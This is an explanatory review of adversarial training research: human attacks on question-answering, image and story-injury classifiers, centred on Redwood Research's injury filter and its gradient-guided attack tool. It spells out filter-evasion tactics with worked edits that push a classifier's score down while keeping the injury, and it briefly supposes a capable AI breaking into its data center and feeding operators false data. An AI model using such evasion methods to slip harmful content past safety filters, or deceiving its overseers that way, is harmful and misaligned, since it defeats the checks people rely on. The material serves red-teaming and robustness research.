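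The attackers' choice of questions may explain much of this. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", but only 50 of those that fooled BERT did. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so people who earned a bonus for its mistakes had reason to ask about other things. Training a model only on the successful questions therefore gave it few "when" questions, which are common and useful. Kaushik and colleagues also found that a random selection of the attackers' questions, including those the model had answered correctly, usually made better training data than the successful ones alone.

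Wallace and colleagues replied that a single round was not enough, and their own results partly support this. Models trained on ordinary data did better than those trained on adversarial data in the early rounds, much as in Kaushik and colleagues' study, but worse in later rounds. The test on which they did worse, however, used the same ten passages as the training data. On two inference tests with other passages, the models from all three groups scored about the same as one another and as the starting model. More rounds therefore made adversarial data better for the passages it covered, but the experiment gives no evidence that the benefit extends to new text. The experiment also used a different task, so it doesn't show that 20 rounds would have changed the result for question answering.

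The results of Nie and colleagues fit this pattern. Their data greatly improved RoBERTa's accuracy on attackers' sentences, but accuracy barely changed on two ordinary inference tests (92.6% before and after on one, and 90.8% and 91.0% on the other). This may be a good result for someone who wants a model that is harder to fool without losing ordinary accuracy, but it is disappointing for someone who hopes that the failures attackers find will make the model better at everything.

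### Questions about photographs

Photographs also give attackers many options, because they can ask about almost any detail. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, crowdworkers asked questions about a picture until a model gave a wrong answer. The model had won a 2020 competition in answering questions about images. One attacker asked for the brand of a television. It was an LG, but three other models tested on the same question answered Sony or Samsung.

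Counting and reading were common weak points for the models. About 42% of the test set questions had numerical answers, compared with 12% in an ordinary collection. In another part of the data, a program that reads text in images could find the answer to about 15% of the questions. People scored 91% on the test set, which suggests the questions were not especially confusing, while none of the other models scored above 34%.

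Attackers needed an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds to find a failure, and the reported rate of validated failures was 37.69%. The overall verified rate in Nie and colleagues' Adversarial NLI collection was 9.52%, so the paper concludes that models are much easier to fool with questions about images.

That comparison exaggerates the difference. The 9.52% includes two rounds against models that had already trained on attackers' sentences, whereas nobody had hardened the image model. The first-round rate of 18.33% is fairer to compare. The image study's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports 28,522 validated failures among 75,669 questions, but at 5.25 tries each, that many failures would have taken about 150,000 questions. The 37.69% may therefore be a share of something other than all attempts.

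The gap looks smaller when measured by tries and time. On both measures, the image model falls between the first round of Adversarial NLI (3.4 tries and 199 seconds) and the second (6.4 tries and 355 seconds). It seems to have been easier to fool than a hardened inference model, but not clearly easier than an unhardened one. Even this comparison is approximate, because the rules for giving up also differed. Attackers could skip a picture after three unsuccessful questions.

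The study had only one round, so it gives a baseline success rate but can't show how much retraining would have slowed the attackers. One small test suggests progress would have been gradual. After further training on about 5,100 of the failures, another model's accuracy on the rest rose only from 28.7% to 33.1%.

Some of the failures were specific to the model that people had attacked. It got about 10% of the test questions right, while a model of the same design, trained from a different random starting point, got 27%. Most other models also scored close to 27%, so most of the questions exposed weaknesses that these models shared.

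### What is known about newer models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated either collection with current models and timed the attackers. Researchers have instead tested newer models on failures that people found earlier. For example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested large language models on the third round of Adversarial NLI because it is the hardest.

Questions that fool models become easier for them over time. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compared four collections of difficult questions using answers from people and from ten models, including GPT-4. For each collection, they estimated how likely an above-average person was to answer correctly and subtracted the same estimate for an above-average model. A positive difference means the questions are still harder for models than for people.

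The difference was −0.05 for a 2021 set of fact-checking claims, a task close to natural language inference, so the models were by then slightly ahead of the people. In 2020, a set of trivia questions written to fool earlier systems was the most difficult of the four for models. Its difficulty fell sharply over the next four years, but people still led by 0.09. The largest difference, 0.17, was for a new set that Sung and colleagues had people write for the study. GPT-4 and the other models had particular trouble with its commonsense questions and those requiring several steps of reasoning.

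People could therefore still write questions that were harder for the models of 2024 than for other people. How long they now need to find each failure is unknown, and it can't be inferred from the age of the older collections. The sentences of 2019 are in the test sets because they fooled the models of 2019, which gives any later model an advantage, and later models may also have trained on them or on similar sentences. An attacker working with a current model can write something new and adjust it after each answer.

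## A filter for injuries in stories: attacks with and without a tool

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, chose a simpler task than sentence inference. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier had to reject the proposed sentence if it introduced an injury. After a rejection, the language model proposed another sentence, up to 100 times. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but the researchers wanted failures that people without special training could recognize and a rule that a small model could learn reasonably well.

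According to Ziegler and colleagues, most earlier projects chose tasks so hard for the model that people could easily find failures without help. After the injury classifier's first adversarial training, people had more trouble finding its failures, so the researchers built a tool to help them. Thomas, a co-author, also tried a sentiment classifier from the Dynabench platform and thought it was much less robust than the injury classifier.

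### What counted as an injury

A sentence was injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted as injuries.

The rule is only a few lines long, but a writer can describe an injury without mentioning a weapon, a wound or blood. In one text that an attacker got past a partly hardened classifier, John tells Sara that if he manages to wound a man, he will send her a message about the weather. In the new sentence, she receives the message "Looks like we are going to have some snow tomorrow". Only a reader who remembers the plan can tell that the man is hurt.

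Ziegler and colleagues had contractors label texts from a fan fiction archive as training data. Only about 2.4% of random continuations introduced an injury, so the researchers searched for texts likely to include one, such as those that contained "sliced" and a word like "sword" but no food word like "bread". About 10% of the resulting 166,210 texts were injurious. The researchers trained DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million parameters, to classify the texts, and they counted a text as injurious if a labeler answered "unsure".

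### Three kinds of attack

People could easily break the first classifier. Contractors wrote texts from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit a text once its score fell below 0.05. Partway through, the researchers replaced the classifier with one trained on the texts collected so far, hoping that the contractors would have to find new kinds of failure.

The researchers then had GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrase these texts. They discarded any paraphrase that the classifier rejected, kept between five and ten of the others for each original, and had people label them. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview by Filan, Ziegler explained that people can check for an injury much faster than they can write one, so paraphrasing produced more training data for the same amount of human time. But most of the paraphrases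 contained no injury, either because GPT-3 had left it out or because the original never had one.

For the last and largest set of failures, contractors used the attack tool to edit existing texts. The final column of this table is the product of the two before it.

| How the texts arose | Texts for training | Share injurious | Injurious texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wrote them from scratch | 1,492 | 46% | about 690 |
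| GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten texts | 12,514 | 21% | about 2,600 |
| People edited existing texts with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | about 3,000 |

Contractors got better at using the tool to produce real failures. At first, labelers judged 40% of their texts injurious and 30% harmless, and were unsure about the rest. By the end, they judged 70% injurious and 10% harmless. Ziegler and colleagues monitored each contractor's results and showed contractors how other people had labeled some of their texts. This probably helped, and practice may have too.

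During this stage, too, the researchers retrained the classifier once. The time for each new example rose from 13 minutes to 22.

### How the tool works

A contractor who wrote from scratch had to keep inventing ways to describe an injury. With the tool, the contractor started from an injury description that the classifier flagged and edited it until the classifier accepted it.

The tool highlights in yellow the words most likely to affect the score. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Changing one of these numbers very slightly also changes the score slightly, and the gradient measures how steeply the score responds. For each word, the tool calculates the overall size of the gradient:

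highlight strength = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Here g₁ to gₙ are the gradients for the n numbers in the word's embedding. The highlighting is only a rough guide because it reflects tiny changes to these numbers, whereas replacing a word changes them a lot. It also doesn't show whether a replacement would raise or lower the score.

The menu of replacements solves both problems by testing actual words. When the attacker clicks on a token (a word or piece of a word), another language model suggests plausible replacements. The tool puts each suggestion into the text, runs the classifier, and lists the suggestions by how far they lower the score. Clicking between two tokens brings up a similar list of tokens to insert. Attackers can also type anything they like and edit the first three sentences as well as the fourth.

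Suppose a story has Nora, in white stockings, carrying a cake down the cellar stairs. The fourth sentence is "She slipped on the last step and cut her knee", which scores 0.93 (all scores here are invented). The attacker clicks on "cut", and the menu lists "bent" (0.15), "crossed" (0.19), "skinned" (0.78) and "hurt" (0.85). "Bent" and "crossed" lower the score most, but they remove the injury, so the attacker picks "skinned" and goes on editing.

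| Edit | Fourth sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | She slipped on the last step and cut her knee. | 0.93 |
| Replace "cut", using the menu | She slipped on the last step and skinned her knee. | 0.78 |
| Replace "slipped", using the menu | She landed on the last step and skinned her knee. | 0.61 |
| Type a new ending | She landed on the last step with one white stocking turning red at the knee. | 0.12 |
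| Insert a word, using the menu | She landed gracefully on the last step with one white stocking turning red at the knee. | 0.04 |

The score is now below 0.05, so the attacker can submit the text. Other people then decide whether Nora is hurt.

A program could make the substitutions by itself, but it would choose "bent". Ziegler told Filan that the person's job was to find the suggestions that have a big effect on the score and still keep the injury.

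People can also accept an edit that temporarily makes the score worse. Ziegler and colleagues published excerpts from a real attack that took 23 minutes and lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.002. Replacements from the menu first brought it down to 0.066. The attacker then typed an extra clause, which raised it to 0.11, and further replacements, mostly in the new clause, lowered it to 0.0059. A program that accepted only edits that lowered the score would never have added the clause. The sentence began as a remark about having to search more than a hundred bodies in one building, but by the end it was barely coherent, and a reader has to work to find the deaths in it.

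### Setting up the timed comparison

Ziegler and colleagues trained four classifiers for the evaluation. The original learned only from ordinary story texts. The second also learned from the handwritten attacks, the third from those and the paraphrases, and the fourth, fully hardened classifier from everything, including the texts made with the tool. For each attack text they added, they removed an ordinary one, so all four classifiers learned from 166,210 texts. The fully hardened classifier's advantage over the original therefore can't have come from more training data. Of its training texts, 18,910, or 11%, came from attacks.

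Contractors then used the tool on all four classifiers, switching daily without knowing which one they had. The experiment ran for 14 days so that everyone would get at least three days with each. Spending a whole day with one classifier also gave them time to learn its weaknesses, as a determined attacker would.

The evaluation used a much stricter threshold than the collection of training data. Ziegler and colleagues had collected data at 0.05 because that let contractors produce more texts. For the evaluation, they chose the lowest threshold at which the filter hardly affected the quality of the stories. This was between 0.0017 and 0.0021 depending on the classifier, or roughly 25 to 30 times lower. The interface rescaled the scores so that contractors still saw a target of 0.05 and couldn't learn anything about the classifier from the number on the screen. Because the thresholds differed,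 the times from the evaluation aren't comparable with the 13 and 22 minutes recorded during training.

### Twenty minutes became forty-four

When attackers used the tool, the time per failure rose at each stage of hardening. In a smaller experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared attacks with and without the tool on only the original and fully hardened classifiers. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

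| Classifier | Time per failure, unaided | Time per failure, with the tool | Gain from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 min (16–24) | 13 min (12–14) | 1.5 times |
| Fully hardened | 44 min (31–67) | 26 min (24–29) | 1.7 times |
| Cost of hardening | 2.2 times | 2.0 times | |

In an eight-hour day, an unaided attacker would find about 24 failures in the original classifier and 11 in the hardened one. With the tool, the numbers would be 37 and 18. Ziegler told Filan that the results were a little disappointing compared with what his team had hoped for, but the doubling is well supported, since the intervals for the two classifiers don't overlap with or without the tool.

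Hardening the classifier slowed unaided attackers by at least as large a proportion as attackers with the tool. This matters because nearly half of the injurious attack texts came from the tool, so the classifier could have learned to resist only the odd wording that the tool tends to produce. Unaided attackers would then have been slowed very little. Training on handwritten and paraphrased texts also made the classifier harder to attack with the tool.

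Hardening added 24 minutes to an unaided attacker's search for a failure (44 − 20), and the tool saved 18 of them (44 − 26). A developer who introduced the tool along with the hardened classifier would see the time per failure rise only from 20 minutes to 26, and could keep collecting training examples at nearly the old rate. But attackers could also use the tool on the original classifier, and hardening still doubled the time per failure for those who had it.

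The tool seems to have helped slightly more against the hardened classifier, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 1.5. If this were a real difference, it would suggest that such tools become more valuable as failures become rarer. The size of the difference is the ratio of the two gains:

(44 ÷ 26) ÷ (20 ÷ 13) ≈ 1.1

A ratio of 1 would mean that the tool helped equally in both cases. Treating the four times as independent gives a rough 95% interval of about 0.7 to 1.7 for this ratio, so the tool could have helped more, equally or less against the hardened classifier.

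Most of this uncertainty comes from the 44-minute estimate for unaided attacks on the hardened classifier. If the true time was 31 minutes, at the bottom of the interval, the tool saved only about 5 minutes, less than the 7 it saved against the original classifier. If it was 67 minutes, the tool saved 41. More unaided attacks on the hardened classifier would have been the easiest way to settle the question, but each additional failure would have taken about 45 minutes to find, and contractors complained that the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

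The intervals may also be too narrow. For the attacks with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual attempts, which treats each attempt as independent. Attempts by the same person are likely to be similar, so a group of contractors with different talents might have produced a result outside these ranges. The experiment only compared having the tool with not having it, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the highlighting and how much from the menu.

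### The earlier estimate of a tenfold gain

An earlier preprint of the paper reported a much larger speedup from the tool. It came from an informal experiment in which one contractor attacked a classifier hardened on the handwritten and paraphrased texts. The contractor produced a verified failure every 20 minutes with the tool, but took three and a half hours to produce one without it. Ziegler and colleagues described the difference as a factor of 10.

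A single success is very weak evidence about how long successes take on average. If failures turn up at random at a steady rate, finding one in 210 minutes gives a 95% confidence interval for the average time of about 38 minutes to more than a hundred hours. At 38 minutes, the tool would have made this contractor less than twice as fast, so the informal result was compatible with the gain of 1.5 to 1.7 that the researchers later measured. The contractor may also have been unusually dependent on the tool or lost patience without it.

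The later figures should replace the tenfold claim as an estimate of how much the tool sped up these contractors. They don't rule out a larger gain for other people, or for a search restricted to more serious failures.

The reported time to find failures in the hardened classifier without tools also differs between versions of the work. The abstract on the conference website states that adversarial training tripled this time, whereas the published paper gives an increase from 20 to 44 minutes, a factor of 2.2. A factor of three is possible given the interval around the 44 minutes, but 2.2 is the best estimate.

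### Whether old failures still worked, and how serious the new ones were

Retraining can undo earlier progress or open new weaknesses, so Ziegler and colleagues tested each classifier on the texts that had fooled the others.

The fully hardened classifier caught most of the texts that had fooled the earlier versions, but texts written to fool it worked nearly as well on those versions. Its remaining weaknesses were therefore mostly old ones that training had not yet removed. This is encouraging for adversarial training, because the training added few new weaknesses that these attackers could find. However, all the test texts came from the same contractors using the same tool, so the result gives little information about other ways of attacking.

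The failures may also have become milder. One researcher rated ten texts per classifier without knowing which classifier each text had fooled. The scale ran from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity), and combined how bad the injury was with how likely it was that the text described one.

| Classifier that the texts had fooled | Average rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|
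| Original | 6.0 (± 1.1) |
| With handwritten attacks added | 6.3 (± 1.3) |
| With paraphrases added | 5.5 (± 1.1) |
| With texts from the tool added | 4.6 (± 1.1) |

The most severe of the ten texts against the original classifier ends with an exasperated character saying of the narrator's hand, "It's your only one!" Readers can infer that the narrator has recently lost the other. In the most severe text against the fully hardened classifier, a woman arrives in the afterlife and sees her father smiling at her. He is probably dead, but the new sentence doesn't mention how or when he died, and she might be seeing him from a distance while he is still alive.

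These ratings are only suggestive. The difference between the original and the fully hardened classifier is 1.4 points, with a rough 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 3. With forty texts and one rater, a different sample or rater could have changed the order.

Because of a misunderstanding with the labeling company, the people who checked the test texts had to answer yes or no and could not choose "unsure", so some borderline examples counted as verified failures. If these were more common among the texts that fooled the hardened classifier, and there is some evidence of this in the ratings, then the time needed to find a clear failure more than doubled. Ziegler and colleagues could have checked this at modest cost by having several people relabel the 1,584 test texts, with "unsure" restored as an option, and counting only those that everyone judged injurious.

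### Ordinary stories

Attackers choose unusual texts, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured the classifiers on ordinary ones. They collected 100,033 new continuations, had two people label each, and found 2,447 that introduced an injury. The classifier that had only handwritten attacks added to its training data missed three of these, and the other three classifiers missed two each.

There were too few misses to show whether hardening helped, hurt or made no difference. If hardening had halved the miss rate, we would expect one miss instead of two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. Reliably detecting a halving would take dozens of misses per classifier, which at this rate means labeling well over a million texts.

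Most of the misses were debatable. For example, all four classifiers accepted a sentence advising someone to remember a past life, which implies that a person once died. The researchers considered only one missed text clearly injurious. It contrasted the narrator, who was content that she would not die forgotten, with someone called Alex. The original classifier accepted this text and the fully hardened one rejected it, but one text is not enough to show an improvement.

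A classifier's misses in random texts don't translate directly into injuries in finished stories, because after a rejection the language model tries again. For a given opening, the chance that the finished story contains a new injury is:

share of proposals that are injurious and accepted ÷ share of all proposals accepted

If the classifier rejects 90% of proposals for a battle scene, and 1% of all proposals are injuries it wrongly accepts, then 10% of finished sentences will introduce an injury (0.01 ÷ 0.10). If it accepts every proposal for a quiet breakfast scene, the same 1% of wrongly accepted injuries will make up only 1% of finished sentences. Violent openings give the classifier more chances to err before the story can continue, so Ziegler and colleagues gave them more weight. They estimated that 0.003% of finished sentences introduced an injury with the original classifier and 0.002%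 with the fully hardened one. Both intervals started at zero, and the higher of their upper limits was 0.007%.

Without a filter the rate was about 2.4%, so the original classifier had already reduced the rate by a factor of roughly 800 before anyone attacked the classifier. The strict threshold accounts for much of this reduction. The classifiers rejected more than half of all proposals, but raters still preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones between 49.2% and 49.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference in quality. In a sample of 5,000 openings, the original classifier rejected all 100 proposals for 4 openings, and the fully hardened one did so for 13. One partly hardened classifier rejected every continuation of a passage about the ingredients of a magic potion.

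At a failure rate of 0.003%, a person reading finished sentences at random would need to read about 33,000 to find one failure. At ten seconds each, that would take more than 90 hours, while an attacker without a tool needed 20 minutes. But the attackers could write sentences that the language model would almost never produce. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly because restrictions would have slowed the contractors down. The researchers also expected that powerful AI systems might one day deliberately try to get past their filters, so they wanted the attacks to expose every weakness, including those that current language models would not trigger.

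## What the contractors did not find, and why

After the first version of the paper came out, Thomas spent about 40 minutes with the attack tool and found a much worse failure than most of the contractors' texts. In the story, a couple talk quietly about walking in a garden. In the new sentence, the man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, followed by unrelated phrases about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier gave it a score of 0.10%, below even the strict thresholds of the evaluation.

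The paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler, described this failure in a September 2022 reassessment, posted under the username dmz. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, dmz (2022) wrote that the original announcement had been too positive. His team had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen well short. But he didn't think they had shown that adversarial training can't work, because mistakes in carrying it out could explain the results.

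Ziegler and colleagues describe a similar text that a researcher found in about an hour, in which the man's heart explodes. The two stories open in almost the same words, so they probably exploit the same weakness and aren't independent discoveries. One or two successes also can't establish how long such a search takes on average. But they do show that someone who knew the classifier well could find a blatant failure in not much more time than the 26 minutes that contractors with the same tool needed to find a typical, milder one.

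### Working at the edge of the definition

The attack page told contractors to lower the score while keeping the text violent, and added that "your label for it should still clearly be a Yes". Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, also mentions a minimum severity. So the rules excluded the mildest cases, but contractors gained nothing by making an injury worse than the minimum. According to dmz, the instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, so people naturally worked close to the border.

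In a typical text that got past the fully hardened classifier, a woman has just struggled to cut an enemy's throat. In the new sentence she tells her companion that he made it look easy yesterday. A reader has to infer that he killed someone the same way the day before.

Suppose an attacker has two ways to finish a story in which Jonas climbs onto the roof to replace a tile. All the numbers are invented.

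| | Hinted injury | Plain injury |
|---|---|---|
| New sentence | By evening Ilse had moved his bed downstairs, next to the kitchen. | Jonas fell and broke his back on the paving, still reciting the ferry timetable and the price of lamp oil. |
| Score | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Time to write | 20 min | 60 min |
| Severity (1 to 10) | 2 | 9 |
| Points per hour, one point per text | 3 | 1 |
| Points per hour, one point per unit of severity | 6 | 9 |

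Both texts score below 0.05, but an attacker who wants the lowest score, or the most accepted texts per hour, will choose the hint. If attackers earn points for severity, the plain injury earns more per hour because it is 4.5 times as severe and takes only three times as long to write. If it took two hours, it would earn 4.5 points an hour, less than the hint, and the attacker would go back to hints. A developer could then make the points rise more steeply with severity, or give none for mild cases.

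Redwood stopped the project without trying this. It's also unclear whether pay affected the contractors' choices, because an outside firm handled the contracting and Ziegler and colleagues had no wage figures to report.

Software security offers some evidence that attackers respond to this kind of reward. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the reward for the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Google received three more top-tier flaws a month after the change, and the number that reviewers marked as exceptional rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Two other Google programs, whose rewards stayed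 the same, had no significant increase. People who had taken part before the change contributed more of the top-tier flaws than they used to, so the higher reward seems to have redirected existing attackers as well as attracting a few very productive new ones.

The top tier, though, reflects the importance of the target rather than the severity of the flaw. The number of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose by only 55%, even though the average payment for them more than tripled. The evidence that the new rewards caused this increase is also weaker, because Google didn't assign them at random and other events that summer may have contributed. Still, the clearest change was in the kind of flaw whose reward Google had raised most, which suggests that a developer who wants severe failures should pay for severity itself.

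Ziegler also blamed the definition of an injury. He told Filan that his team had counted ambiguous cases as injuries, which made sense for training but filled the evaluation with borderline examples. He wished they had defined a failure narrowly and trained the classifier to reject a wider range of texts, to leave a safety margin. Under that definition, the sentence about Jonas's bed would be a useful training example, but accepting it would not count as a failure.

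### One update during the whole collection

Contractors also had little reason to give up a tactic that worked, because the researchers retrained the classifier only once while collecting texts with the tool. Surge AI reports that simple tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed from the start. One tactic that worked was to write that something must happen to prevent an injury, and then that it did not happen. Another was to describe an injury in poetic language, for example by mentioning the color of a liquid without calling it blood. Once the contractors found a tactic like this, they wrote many variations on it, much as the hate speech attackers had reused their templates.

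dmz thinks that many small batches, with retraining after each, would have forced contractors to keep finding new tactics. With only one update, their training texts came in two batches of about 2,450 on average, and each batch could contain hundreds of variations on the same idea. Retraining after every 250 texts would have given contractors about 20 versions to attack. Computing power need not have prevented this, since a single training run took 12 hours on one graphics processor and could have finished overnight. Labelers would have had to keep up, however.

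Frequent retraining helps only if a small batch of attacks is enough to teach the classifier to recognize a tactic. In a later study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues retrained classifiers after every 200 new attacks. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. But the attacker was a program that added a short string of text to the end of each input, a much narrower tactic than any the contractors used. The study also didn't compare small batches with one large one, so how often to retrain against human attackers remains a matter of judgment.

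### Whether the classifier learned the style of the attacks

dmz suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning what attack texts look like and not what injuries look like. Texts made with the tool often have strange wording, and a much larger share of them contained an injury than of the ordinary training texts. Strange wording was therefore a good reason to raise the score, whatever the sentence meant. At a threshold of about 0.002, a small increase would be enough for a rejection.

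After publication, his team checked the classifier on rewrites held out of its training data. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted over 99% of them as harmless. According to the paper, labelers had judged 67% of these rewrites injurious, so the classifier must have scored at least 98% of the injurious ones below 0.5. If it had learned only that two in three strangely worded texts contain an injury, it would have scored them all around 0.67 and rejected every one, so it had not learned even this link between style and injury.

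The classifier may still have learned something. With the strict threshold, it missed few of these injurious rewrites, so most of them must have scored between about 0.002 and 0.5. Training may have raised their scores slightly, either because the classifier had partly learned to recognize the injuries or because it had begun to score strange wording a little higher. Some may also have scored above the strict threshold from the start, since contractors had only needed to get below 0.05.

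dmz attributes the poor result to the size of the model, which he thinks was too small to learn much from about 6,000 human-written attacks. The attacks were also a small part of the training data, but this is probably not the main reason. Ziegler and colleagues had tried including the smaller sets of attack texts three to five times over, with almost no effect.

Developers could test in several ways whether a classifier has merely learned the attackers' style. They could train it on texts from half the contractors and test it on texts from the other half, whose favorite tactics it has not seen. They could also test it against a new method of attack. The timed attacks without the tool did this to some extent, but the attackers were still contractors from the same project and may have used the same few tactics. Researchers could also write a set of blatant failures for the original classifier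 and count how many the hardened one catches.

An easier check would have needed no new texts. Labelers judged about 250 of the 1,584 test rewrites harmless. Some of these had been aimed at the original classifier, and they look much like the injurious ones aimed at it. The hardened classifier has learned something about injuries if it rejects mainly the injurious ones, but it is responding to style if it rejects both kinds about equally often.

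Howe and colleagues ran a test of the second kind with their automated attack. They trained classifiers on inputs with the added string at the end, then moved the string. When it came 90% of the way through the input, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted it well. The classifiers had apparently learned to resist the string in a particular place, and only the larger ones could resist it even a short distance away.

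They also trained classifiers on a weak attack, which adds random text, and tested them on a much stronger one, which chooses the text to lower the score. For small models, the strong attack's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. This somewhat supports dmz's view that practice on easy attacks is poor preparation for hard ones. But the strong attack searches more effectively rather than producing a more severe failure, so the result doesn't show whether training on hinted injuries would protect against plain ones.

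### Would a larger model have understood?

One objection is that the classifier was too small to follow these stories. In a comment on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 answered wrongly when he gave it Thomas's text and asked directly whether it contained violence, but found the violent clause when he prompted it to go through the text one step at a time. He had slightly reworded this prompt because a more common instruction to reason step by step often produced confused answers.

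Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had made the text to fool one particular classifier. He is right that old failures are a weak test of a new model. The test that matters is how hard it is to find a failure by attacking the new model itself. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed when asked directly, so the reasoning did seem to help. He agreed that it would be interesting to see how hard such a system is to attack.

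Setting a strict threshold for such a system would also be awkward, because it answers yes or no instead of producing a score. Pope suggested having it answer many times and rejecting the text if enough answers were yes. Matching a threshold of 0.18% this way would take about 550 answers per sentence (1 ÷ 0.0018).

Ziegler and colleagues accept that a larger model would probably have done much better, but they expected the situation to stay basically the same because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people do. Models have improved enormously since then, but nobody seems to have repeated the injury experiment with a current one.

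The results of Howe and colleagues support only part of the objection. Without adversarial training, larger models weren't reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the automated attack succeeded almost every time against their smallest model and less than 20% of the time against their largest, which had about 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become equally resistant, though more computing power. This fits dmz's explanation that his small model couldn't learn enough from 6,000 attacks.

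### Failures that require competence

dmz had another reason not to just repeat the project with a larger model. The injury classifier could fail by accident, whenever it didn't understand that someone was hurt. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but this would teach the researchers little about the failures that worried them most, in which a capable AI system deliberately does something harmful. His example is a system that breaks into the data center where it runs and feeds false data to its operators. A weak system can't do this by accident, and a capable one can avoid it by not trying.

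Ziegler therefore proposed tasks in which failure requires competence. His team could have counted only vividly described injuries as failures and trained the story-writing model to avoid them, with no separate classifier. A very weak model would almost never describe an injury vividly. A model that did would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn not to. Ziegler admitted to Filan that even this would fall short of what he wanted, because such a failure wouldn't have to be deliberate.

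This is a sensible way to choose an experiment about deliberate misbehavior. It doesn't help someone who has to filter hateful messages, because people will keep writing messages that the filter can't interpret correctly, and those failures do harm whether or not they required competence.

When a reader asked why the project had ended if its leaders knew what to change, dmz answered that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch, and that his team could learn faster on simpler tasks. The team moved to tasks where a program can check every answer, and planned to study how often to retrain and whether training has to include the worst failures. Experiments on these tasks are much quicker, but they involve no human attackers, so they can't show whether people would write more severe texts if they were paid more for them.

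## Other aids for attackers: highlighting, generated drafts and practice

The attack tool for the injury classifier combined highlighting with suggested replacements. Other researchers have built aids that mainly either point to words worth changing, supply a draft to edit, or propose areas to search. Most of the models in these studies had never been hardened. The main exception is the question-answering model of Bartolo and colleagues, which had already been trained on questions that people wrote to fool earlier models.

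### Showing which words matter

Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Challenge AI's Mind*, asked crowdworkers to write sentences that a classifier would wrongly label positive, negative or neutral. After each attempt, the interface colored words green if they had pushed the classifier toward a positive label and red if they had pushed it toward a negative one. The colors came from LIME, which estimates each word's influence by deleting words at random and recording how the prediction changes.

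In the paper's example, an attacker writes that crowdsourcing is an "excellent" approach and sees "excellent" highlighted in green. She changes it to "effective", and the classifier labels the sentence neutral. But "effective" is weaker praise, so a careful reader might also label the sentence neutral. Highlighting tends to draw attention to the words that carry the meaning, and changing those words can remove what the classifier was supposed to detect.

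In the experiment, 66 workers started with an empty box and saw no colors. Another 46 saw the colors and also started from a sentence that had already fooled the classifier. The average worker took 56.4 seconds per sentence with these aids and 65.4 without them, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The average success rate was about 38% in both groups.

The totals look better for the aids. Aided workers produced 108 confirmed failures in 293 attempts (37%), and unaided workers produced 75 in 262 (29%). The two comparisons differ because an average over workers counts every worker equally, however many attempts they made, while a few prolific workers can dominate the totals. With so few workers, it's hard to say which comparison is the better guide.

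Neither comparison isolates the effect of the colors. Fu and colleagues think the workers saved time by editing a sentence instead of writing one, and suspect that the workers did not understand the colors. The researchers planned a further experiment to separate the effects of the two aids.

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, gave a similar display to people who knew their task much better. These attackers wrote questions for Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which a moderator reads out clues, starting with the hardest, and players interrupt when they know the answer. As they typed, the attackers saw the model's top five guesses, the point in the question where it first got the answer right, and the words that had influenced the model.

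For a neural model, the display calculated a word's importance from the numbers v₁ to vₙ in its embedding and the corresponding gradients g₁ to gₙ:

importance = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ

This estimates how much the model's confidence would fall if the word's embedding were replaced with zeros, which is roughly like deleting the word. Unlike the injury tool's measure, it can be positive or negative, so it distinguishes words that support the answer from words that count against it. Both measures are only rough guides.

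One example begins with a question about Johannes Brahms that mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, an archivist who showed Brahms some music. The model answers correctly almost at once. The question's author realizes that Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with a description of his job, and the model then answers Chopin. When the model later recognizes the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", the author translates the title into German.

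In this way, 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. The questions were fair to people, since experienced players answered 89.7% of a sample correctly, compared with 84.2% of ordinary championship questions. But every author had the display, so these results can't show how much it helped.

Questions written against a search-based system also fooled neural models, but questions written against a neural model hardly affected the search-based system. The writers saw highlighting with both systems, so this difference may come from the systems themselves. Highlighting might still encourage attacks that work on only one model, because it directs people to the cues that model uses.

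### Drafts for the attacker to edit

Bartolo and colleagues had a language model draft questions for workers. A worker marked an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and the model proposed a question. The worker could accept it, rewrite it, ask for another or ignore the model. Three other people then checked each question.

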